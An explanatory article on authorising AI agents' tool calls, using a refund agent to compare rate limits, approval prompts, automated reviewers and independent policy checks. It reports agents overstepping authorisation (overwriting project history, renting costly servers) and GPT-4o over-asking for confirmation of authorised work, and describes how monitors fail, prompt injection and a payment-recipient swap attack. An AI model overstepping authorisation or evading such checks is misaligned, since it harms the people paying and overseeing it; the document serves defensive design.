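# In-path constraints and independent authorisation in AI agents

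## How an agent's tool call takes effect and who may permit it

An AI agent consists of a language model, which pursues a task by choosing which tool calls to make, and the software that runs the model, called the harness. A tool call is a structured request for a system outside the model to read, write, send or execute something, for example to query a database or move money. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls and returns the results.

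Companies that deploy agents mostly restrain them from inside this arrangement. They cap the number of calls, ask a person to approve some of them, and instruct or train the model to refuse others. These are in-path constraints, meaning limits, prompts or filters that the agent's own model or harness applies while it works. Independent authorisation is a different thing. Here a component that the agent can neither alter nor avoid decides whether a principal may perform a given action, and enforces the answer. (A principal is a person, organisation or program to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions.)

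### One refund, step by step

Suppose a company's support agent can issue refunds. The harness stores a key to the company's account at a payments service, which allows refunds of up to $5,000 on any order. But the company intends the agent to refund only the order of the customer it is serving, and only up to $100 without a supervisor.

| Refund | Can the key do it? | Does the company permit it? |
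|---|---|---|
| $60 on the customer's own order | Yes | Yes |
| $400 on the customer's own order | Yes | Only with a supervisor |
| $60 on another customer's order | Yes | No |
| $5,000 on another customer's order | Yes | No |

Now suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken.

1. The harness sends the model the company's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools. One of them is a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount.
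2. The model outputs a request with the tool's name, the order number and the figure 60. No money has moved yet.
3. The harness reads the request, attaches the stored key and sends it to the payments service.
4. The service recognises the key, finds the amount within the $5,000 limit and pays.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then writes a reply to the customer or outputs another call.

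The big developers document the same loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* also divides the exchange into five steps, and lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do. However, Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. The code of the company using the agent usually receives these calls only after they have finished, which is too late to insert a check. The refund tool runs in the company's own code, so a check could still stop the payment between steps 2 and 4.

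### What the key proves

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguishes the two and illustrates authorisation with an airline. A reservation agent can cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but he can't print the full passenger list because the airline wants a manager to review any police request for it. The $100 rule similarly lets the clerk handle ordinary cases and sends unusual ones to someone senior.

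At step 4, the payments service authenticates the key and finds that the account behind it may refund up to $5,000. Every row of the table is authorised under the service's own policy. But the service doesn't know which customer is in the chat and has no copy of the company's rules, so it can't check whether those rules permit the refund. No system that could check this has been asked to.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls a plain key like this one a bearer secret. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and the service cannot tell a call by the intended agent from one made by a compromised agent or induced by an attacker. The key makes a refund possible, but neither the key nor the model's request shows that anybody permitted this particular refund. The paper treats model output as an input to the authorisation decision,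 never as the decision itself. This seems right even for a model that is nearly always correct, because the company gave it no power to decide whose money to return.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program led into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

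Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had to write usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

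No check was skipped. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user's and its own. Authority here is the power, granted by a system, to bring about an outcome or to make a binding decision about it. The compiler's code had no way to mark which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then discovered that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and carry the permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, so a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

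The refund agent can fail in the same way as the compiler. If a customer types the number of someone else's order, the model copies it into the call, and the harness attaches a key that covers every order the company has taken. The agent is also harder to reason about than the compiler was. Someone could in principle have found Tymshare's flaw by examining every place where the compiler wrote a file, but a model's arguments don't come from code that anyone can examine in this way. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that they are samples from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the context window (the model's current input), including whatever the agent has retrieved. The order number might therefore come from an attached document or an old support ticket. When the model follows text in such material as if it were an instruction from its user, this is called prompt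 injection. A misread digit would do the same damage without an attacker.

A service can check the argument of a tool call, but this check can fail when a language model chooses the argument. *The Stochastic Deputy* describes the usual check for services that hold data for many tenants (separate customers of one service). A principal *p* sends a request that names a tenant *t*, and the service returns the data only if *t* belongs to *E(p)*, the set of tenants *p* is entitled to. The paper argues that this check is sound for conventional software but fails for a language model, because *t* then depends on the context window and an adversary can write to part of that window. In the refund case, the payments service recognises the company as the principal and *E(p)* contains every order, so the check always passes.

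The paper aims to reduce what the request can reach and to stop model output from changing it. OpenAI recommends a small version of this, but to reduce the model's work, not as a security measure. Its guide tells developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the code already knows. In the guide's refund example, if the application already has the order number, the code should supply it instead of the tool taking it as an argument. For the support agent, this would prevent the cases in the third and fourth rows of the table, provided the code takes the number from the customer's login and not from the chat. It would not prevent the case in the second row as long as the model still chooses the amount.

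### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard design for a check that a hostile program can't bypass is older than Hardy's paper. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel behind the report worried most about a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could write programs. Keeping outsiders out doesn't stop such a user, so the system has to limit each program to the references "authorized (by an external authority)" for that program's user.

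Anderson called the idea a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The report set three requirements for it.

- **Always invoked.** If a system suspends the check for some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
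- **Protected from tampering.** Anyone who can change the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case.

These requirements are demanding, as the report showed with a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had already broken into it several times.

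The refund agent can fail in the same ways. If the company also runs a nightly script that issues refunds with the same key and no check, the security of the refund system depends on that script too.

Three years after the report, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the "always invoked" requirement the name it still has, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied the rule to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request, so authorisation depends on authentication. They were also suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering an earlier answer, because the authority may have changed since. A supervisor who approves "refunds for this customer" at the start of a long chat has created such a remembered answer.

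Current systems usually split the monitor into two parts. The policy decision point evaluates a request against policy and returns allow or deny. The policy enforcement point holds back the action until the decision arrives, and blocks it if the decision is deny. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final standard of the OpenID Foundation, defines a common format for the requests and decisions that pass between the two. For the kettle, the enforcement point would request a decision on whether the support agent, acting for this customer, may refund $60 on this order. The decision point would look up who owns the order, compare the amount with $100, and return allow. It has to get the owner from the order database, because an owner's name supplied by the model would be another argument that a stranger's text could have influenced.

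A monitor's decisions are only as good as its policy and the facts it relies on. *Agenra* (2026) describes an agent monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, which is about as far as possible to take Anderson's third requirement. The paper also describes failures that the proofs don't rule out. A compromised directory can return a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. If the refund policy contained the $100 limit but omitted the rule about ownership, a flawless monitor would still approve $60 refunds on strangers' orders.

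### Two meanings of "in-path"

An independent check must be in the path of a tool call to block it, just as a rate limit must, although the term "in-path constraint" may suggest that independent checks are elsewhere. A component that only receives copies of the calls can report a bad refund but can't stop it. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for authorising agents' calls, puts a "trusted execution controller" between the model's proposed calls and the software that runs the tools, and the controller decides which calls run.

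"In the path" can mean two things. It can mean that a check sits between the request and its effect, as every blocking check must. It can also mean that the check is part of the agent's own execution, where the model or harness applies it. "In-path constraint" uses the second meaning, which concerns who controls the check.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe hardware that sits between the processor and the memory and compares every address with a permitted range, which it reads from a register. They note that if any running program could load any range into that register, there would be no protection. The hardware would still sit in the same place and compare every address. Protection depends on a second rule, that only the supervisor program may change the register.

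A line of code that refuses refunds above $100 can be either an in-path constraint or independent authorisation, depending on where it runs. It is an in-path constraint in a harness whose files the agent can edit, and independent authorisation in a separate service that the agent can't modify and that alone holds the payments key. An intermediate case is a limit fixed in harness code that the model has no means of changing. This limit is quite firm against the model, but it fails if someone compromises the harness or if the agent finds another route to the key.

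In-path constraints can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many unprotected systems of their day had features for preventing mistakes. These features could be good enough that any remaining breach was probably deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder did not call that security. Preventing mistakes may be most of what a company needs if its main worry is an agent that garbles an order number. How much more it needs depends on which failures each of four mechanisms catches. Rate limits cap how many refunds the agent issues or how much it pays out. Approval prompts hold a refund until a person or a second model agrees. Content policies use instructions, training and filters to keep the model from requesting the wrong refund. An independent authorisation check decides on each refund outside the agent's control.

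## Rate limits and spending caps

A rate limit caps how many times a caller can do something in a given period. Many rate limits use the token bucket, an algorithm from computer networking. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* defines it with an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate and loses any that overflow. Sending a packet of data takes one token. If the bucket is empty, the packet breaks the limit. If the bucket is full, the sender can send a burst as large as the bucket. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text, also called tokens, by which model providers measure and charge for use.)

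### Seventy refunds an hour

For the support agent, the limiter applies to refunds instead of packets. Its two settings are the bucket size *b* and the refill rate *r*.

1. The bucket starts with *b* tokens.
2. The limiter adds *r* tokens a minute and discards any above *b*.
3. When the agent requests a refund, the limiter removes one token and lets the call through.
4. If no token is left, the limiter refuses calls until another token arrives.

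In *t* minutes the agent can make at most *b* + *rt* refunds, using the *b* tokens it started with and the *rt* tokens that arrive. With a bucket of 10 tokens and one new token a minute, it can make at most 10 + 60 = 70 refunds in an hour, and the first 10 could go out within seconds.

The payments key allows $5,000 per refund, so this limit exposes 70 × $5,000 = $350,000 an hour. If the payments service capped each refund at $100, the exposure would fall to $7,000 an hour, though supervisors would need a separate key for larger refunds. To reduce the exposure that far with the rate limit alone, the company would have to allow only one refund an hour, which is too few for a support desk. Any rate limit has to be high enough for genuine demand. If a busy hour brings 50 legitimate refunds, the limit must allow 50, and anyone who has taken control of the agent could use that capacity on a quiet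 night.

The bucket also takes one token for every refund, whether it is $60 for the broken kettle or $5,000 on a stranger's order. It limits how often refunds happen but doesn't check whether each one is permitted.

### What the limit counts

Networks often deduct one token per byte instead of one per packet, so that large packets use up more of the allowance. A company can likewise deduct one token from the agent's allowance for each dollar refunded. A budget of $1,000 an hour would stop the $5,000 refund but still let through sixteen $60 refunds on other customers' orders.

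Most spending caps for agents limit the cost of running the agent. Such a cap does little to limit the refunds, since the agent could probably issue all 70 for a few dollars' worth of model use. Running costs are also harder to cap. A refund's amount is in the request, so a limiter can subtract it beforehand, but the cost of a model call isn't known until the model has finished writing. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a limiter that reserves a cautious estimate before each call and refuses any call that would exceed the cap. The default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the text first made the estimate nearly exact, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. Reasoning models are a further problem because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover.

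Two other mechanisms are concurrency caps, which limit how many calls can run at the same time, and circuit breakers, which count failures. After several failures in a row, a circuit breaker "opens" and blocks calls for a while, then lets one through to test whether the service has recovered. This stops an agent from repeatedly calling a broken service, but it doesn't catch a refund to the wrong person, because the payments service processes that refund without an error.

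| Mechanism | Example setting | Most it allows in an hour, at $5,000 per refund | Allows one $60 refund on a stranger's order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call limit | Bucket of 10, one refill a minute | $350,000 | Yes |
| Money budget | $1,000 an hour | $1,000, in smaller refunds | Yes |
| Concurrency cap | One refund at a time, two seconds each | $9,000,000 | Yes |
| Circuit breaker | Opens after five failures in a row | No bound while refunds succeed | Yes |

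### Where the counter sits

Suppose the support agent starts five sub-agents and divides a backlog of complaints among them. If each sub-agent's harness creates its own bucket, the five can make 350 refunds in an hour, worth up to $1.75 million, even though nobody raised the limit. Sharing one bucket among all five would bring the total back to 70, but a single sub-agent stuck in a loop could then use up every token and leave the other four unable to issue legitimate refunds.

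A shared counter also has to check and subtract in one indivisible step. Otherwise two sub-agents can each see that $10 is left, each make an $8 call, and together spend $16. In Khan's tests with sub-agents sharing one budget, a counter without a lock exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter exceeded it in none of 30. Khan's own limiter uses Rust's ownership rules, which prevent the faulty version from compiling. It did no better than the lock in these runs, but it doesn't rely on a programmer remembering to add one.

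*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, treats all the work in one task as a single unit and sets one ceiling on its permissions, but not on its requests or spending. Rate limits and spending caps also need to be counted across the whole task, or the agent's total allowance grows each time it delegates.

Loops raise a similar problem. Agent frameworks, the libraries programmers use to build harnesses, usually offer a cap on how many times the model can run within a task. The cap works only if it covers the steps that repeat. If an agent is limited to ten turns, but a second program rejects its answer and starts it again, the count resets on every restart and nothing limits the number of restarts.

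In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such gaps in 6,549 public code repositories for agents. Their tool traces how an agent's output can lead back to another model or tool call, and checks whether a firm limit covers each path. It flagged 74 cases, and the researchers manually confirmed 68, across 47 projects. One of the projects was an assistant published by the chip maker NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a real one and tried again, with no limit on attempts and a longer, more expensive input each time. The 47 projects are under 1% of those searched, though the tool detects only loops visible in the source code. The findings show that nothing would stop these loops, but they don't show that any loop had cost anyone money.

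### OpenPort and cloud guidance

Like the $100 check, a limiter can run in the harness or on a server that the agent doesn't control. Recent designs put it on the server. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's applications. The gateway must limit requests for each combination of key and network address. The specification recommends but doesn't require limits per application, customer organisation or tool.

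The reference version accepts a request only if it has accepted fewer than 240 from the same key and address in the previous 60 seconds. Zhu and colleagues call this a fixed window, but under their rule as written, the 60 seconds are counted back from each new request. A counter that reset every minute would be looser, since a caller could send 240 requests just before the reset and 240 just after.

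Either way, a limit of 240 requests a minute suits general traffic but is too high for refunds, since it allows 14,400 requests an hour, or $72 million at $5,000 each. OpenPort protects the money by turning requests to change data into drafts for a person to review, unless a policy exempts them. Because the limit is counted separately for each network address, five sub-agents that share a key but run at five addresses get five allowances, as does a thief who uses a stolen key from five addresses. The optional limit per application would close this gap.

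OpenPort checks each request in a fixed order. The gateway verifies the key and the network address, then applies the rate limit, and finally checks whether the key covers this kind of action and whether policy allows it on this data. Every condition must hold, so a later check can still reject a request that passes the rate limit. Zhu and colleagues call rate limits "necessary but insufficient".

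The recommended response to a refusal also differs. An agent should wait and try again after a rate-limit refusal, but tell an operator and not retry blindly after a policy refusal. Whether waiting helps is a good practical test of which kind of check a company has. An agent can get the stranger's refund past a rate limit by waiting a minute, but not past a policy that checks who owns the order.

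Amazon Web Services separates the two jobs in the same way. Its *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a rate limit for each agent and a cap on parallel tool calls to prevent resource exhaustion. A separate rules engine decides whether each call may run. Its rules can refer to the user's role and the call's arguments, and it denies any call that no rule permits. The company could express its ownership rule in this engine but not as a rate limit.

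### Runaway bills

The best evidence for limits comes from agents that ran without effective ones. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan DN42, a small hobbyist network. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server could have done the job, but the agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeated the order several times. The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

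In the second case, attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency and used them to run Claude models. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month but was billed $14,000 in a single day. It had expected its chatbot to cost less than $100, so a $100 cap enforced before each call would have prevented more than 99% of the loss.

Neither owner had such a cap, and Amazon's budget tool would have been a poor substitute. Its billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ, so a budget rule may act only after the money has been spent. Khan rates Amazon's budget actions, which cut off service at a spending threshold, above any limit in the customer's own code. They are harder for an agent to bypass, but the lag is a reason to doubt that recommendation.

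A prepaid balance that renews automatically sets the size of each payment but does not limit total spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that a weekend of coding cost the head of a software company $1,000, and that the provider charged his card automatically in $1,000 increments.

Other budgets are set but not enforced. Amazon itself spent $1.8 million on a project that used Claude to match authors with product listings, according to Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, which cites a Financial Times report. That was 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000, and nobody noticed for five months. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* suggests that such bills arise when a loop keeps resending a prompt or a job runs on a whole catalogue instead of a sample, though this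 is a general explanation, not a documented cause of Amazon's loss. According to Jacobs, Amazon's engineers are now working on automated limits and faster tracking of spending.

These are striking cases that reached the press, and most overruns are probably smaller. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan's wider catalogue has 110 entries, including feature requests and gaps that maintainers had acknowledged. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. Because Khan searched for overruns, the catalogue shows that they recur across independent projects, but not how common they are.

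### One bad call and slow misuse

A limit helps against a loop or a thief who acts quickly because it slows the losses and gives people time to respond. Under the 70-an-hour limit, someone who steals the refund key can take $350,000 in the first hour, but over a full day the same limit allows 1,450 refunds, or $7.25 million. How much the limit saves therefore depends on how soon somebody notices and revokes the key.

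A rate limit does not prevent harm that fits in one call. The DN42 agent is close to this, because each order was a single request for servers that went on charging by the hour. InfoQ recommends rules that forbid an agent's account from renting expensive types of server, however rarely it does so. Speed can make things worse. In Silverlock's example, an agent connected to both a database and the internet can read a table and send it away before a control tuned to human speed has finished sampling.

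An attacker can also get around a rate limit by spacing out requests. A fraudster who has found a way to get refunds on strangers' orders could take $60 every ten minutes, which adds up to 144 refunds and $8,640 a day. The bucket would be full again a minute after each refund. A daily budget would work better because a running total can catch refunds that are harmless individually but add up to a serious loss. But the budget has to leave room for a normal day's legitimate refunds, so on a slow day the fraudster can take whatever customers don't use.

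## Approval prompts and automated reviewers

The fraudster who takes $60 every ten minutes stays under any workable rate limit, but a person who looked at one of those refunds might notice that the order belongs to somebody else. An approval prompt gives a person the chance to catch this, because the harness runs the call only if they agree. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined. Some products now let a second model review calls instead.

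### Asking a supervisor

Before a supervisor can approve the $400 refund on the customer's own order, something has to flag it for approval. The company could instruct the model to request approval before refunding more than $100, or it could put that rule in the code that runs the refund tool.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared written instructions with a check in code before each tool call, testing seven models on simulated personnel and server-management tasks. In 120 scenarios the agent should have stopped because it lacked a detail, a confirmation or permission. In another 24 the user had clearly authorised the action. With written instructions alone, GPT-4o stopped in 83% of the scenarios where it should have, but carried out only 1 of the 24 authorised actions because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With the check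 in code, it stopped in 90% and carried out 22 of the 24. Instructions did not cause this problem in GPT-5.4-mini or two Gemini models, so a company can't know how instructions will affect its own model without testing it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want company policy, not the model, to define which actions need approval. A model can misjudge which actions are sensitive, and an attacker can manipulate it into treating a risky action as routine. For refunds, the rule is easy to code because it compares the amount with 100. For a wider set of tools, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, lecture slides for people who write their own agents, sorts actions by consequence and reversibility. Reading a file needs no approval. Sending an email or publishing grades needs a person to approve that exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

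The supervisor then needs enough information to judge the refund. A prompt that reads "refund order 48213, $400" is accurate but doesn't show whose order it is. A better prompt would add the name of the customer in the chat, the owner of the order and the price paid, all taken from the company's database rather than from the model.

Coding agents have the same problem, because their approval prompts usually show a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that asks to build a project containing a malicious component. The user sees an ordinary build command and approves it, and the component then reads the user's private login key. Even a prompt that described each call perfectly might not show the combined effect of a series of calls.

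The supervisor's "yes" could cover this refund, every refund to this customer, or every refund under $500. Many agents offer a "don't ask again" button that turns one answer into a standing permission. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. One of the answers would also have stopped Codex from asking about later commands that begin with `sed -i`, which edits files in place, so a user who chose it would have permitted edits to other files too.

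Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions only widen, because products have no systematic way to narrow them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything.

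### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose the supervisor approves a $400 refund on order 48213 and the payment goes out ten minutes later. By then the model may have rewritten the request, or a colleague may have already refunded the order. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that an earlier approval may no longer hold if the evidence has expired, the state of the system or the policy has changed, or someone has altered the action since the decision.

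An attacker can exploit this delay. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for agents that operate a web browser, describes a payment page that shows a harmless recipient while the user reviews it. A script on the page then swaps in a different recipient as the browser submits the form. The money goes to the attacker even though the user read the prompt carefully and it was accurate at the time. In the paper's tests, this trick defeated ordinary approval prompts outright. The proposed defence records the recipient and amount that the user approved and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. If they differ, the browser stops the payment and asks the user again.

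The UT Austin slides describe a fuller version, using the example of an agent that publishes a quiz. For the $400 refund, it would work as follows.

1. The agent prepares a record of the refund without issuing it. The record contains the order number, the amount, the recipient and any preconditions, such as "no earlier refund on this order".
2. Code computes a digest of the record, a short string that changes if anything in the record changes.
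3. The supervisor logs in, reads the record and approves it. The approval contains the digest, the supervisor's identity, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value that works only once.
4. Immediately before payment, code computes the digest again, checks the expiry time and the nonce, and looks up the preconditions in the order database.
5. If everything matches, the refund goes through and the code writes a receipt. Otherwise it stops, and the agent has to prepare a new request.

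| What happens after the supervisor approves | What stops the payment |
|---|---|
| The model changes $400 to $4,000 | The digest no longer matches |
| The harness sends the same refund twice | The nonce has already been used |
| The agent tries to use the approval the next day | The approval expired after 15 minutes |
| A colleague refunds the order by hand | The precondition is no longer true |

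If no supervisor is available, the code should fail closed, meaning it refuses the refund whenever the check is unavailable or returns an error. According to the slides, programmers should never treat an operator's absence as permission. This matters most for agents that run overnight, when nobody is there to answer a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that when Claude Code runs unattended with most permission checks switched off, it denies the few calls that would still need a person's approval.

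Binding ensures that the payment matches what the supervisor approved, but not that the approval was sound. If the prompt left out the order's owner and the supervisor approved a refund on a stranger's order, every check in step 4 would pass. The agent can still issue the refund on its own unless the service that holds the payments key requires the supervisor's approval.

### How often people notice a dangerous command

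Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so an attentive person would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Testing whether users notice unsafe commands requires planting one that they should reject.

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user.

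| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the other cells are calculated from these by subtraction. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

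Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in their sessions, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt after a long run of them. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and some may not have read the prompts.

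The study's testers worked in an environment built for the purpose, with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. These limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 143 and 937. Still, 13.6% does not reliably indicate how often a supervisor would catch a bad refund, because reviewing ten large refunds a day is very different from clicking through shell commands.

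Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people pay little attention to prompts. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. They counted poor review by the user as a cause in 105. In 80 of these the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge (a few reports involved both). Failures of the harness were a cause in 218 and mistakes by the model in 168, so poor review was rarely the only cause. The reports came mostly from people who had noticed a problem and complained, so they can't show how often approval fails.

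Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so developers who were careful with code were not reliably careful with approval prompts.

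Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of what changed in a file) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without looking.

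The developers reported their own behaviour, and they aren't a representative sample. The survey also can't establish that diffs cause more careful approval. But it gives some reason to improve what the prompt shows before adding more warnings.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer as it stood in March 2026. Some calls never reach it, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can check and reverse the change. For the rest, the process has five steps.

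1. The harness takes the record of the session and removes the agent's own commentary and the results of its tool calls. This leaves the user's messages and the tool calls themselves.
2. A model reads what is left, together with a list of rules, and gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
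4. If the final decision is also to block, the harness returns a refusal to the agent with the reason, and tells it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The harness removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a call, for example by claiming that the user already agreed. It removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them, in web pages and files. An attacker who has misled the agent must still get it to make a call that looks acceptable to a reviewer who hasn't read the attacker's text. This partly answers an objection from Wang and colleagues that a model guarding another model is open to the same attacks.

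If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a reviewer with this narrow view can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic tried showing the reviewer everything, but the reviewer then did worse on actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

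Agents that delegate work need an extra check. In a sub-agent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task appears to have the user's permission. The reviewer therefore examines the task before the sub-agent receives it. It examines the sub-agent's actions again before the results go back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

This design would work badly for the support desk. The reviewer wouldn't see the reply from the order database, so it couldn't check who owns an order. It would also treat messages from the user, here the customer, as evidence of permission, so a fraudster's request for a refund on a stranger's order would count as consent to the refund. A programmer using Claude Code usually has the right to change the files in question, but a customer may have no right to the refund.

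### Error rates from different tests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorised. The 17% is about nine misses, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

The quick first answer alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, which would constantly interrupt a busy agent. The second reading in step 3 removes most of these false alarms but also lets more of the overeager actions through.

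The reviewer missed 11% of the commands in the August study, but this doesn't show that it had improved since March. The August commands were clearly dangerous and had been planted in a test. The 52 overeager actions were probably harder to judge because they came from real work and were closely related to what the user wanted.

In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent would overwrite the project's history to do so. The reviewer sometimes accepted the vague request as consent, or treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of this one. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A bound approval avoids this mistake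 because the code only compares the digest of the refund with the digest in the approval, and doesn't have to interpret what the supervisor meant.

The August post also reports results from real use and from two outside companies.

- **Real sessions.** Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.
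- **Planted attacks.** Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it against the attacks that Apollo had shared. This figure includes those attacks, but the reviewer also improved on a set that Anthropic had never seen.
- **Prompt injection.** Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running with the reviewer, and none succeeded. But the success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, so most of the credit belongs to the models. OpenAI's comparable reviewer had more to do. With it, 5.83% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access.

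In March, Anthropic wrote that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of approval prompts, they might do better to set permissions once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

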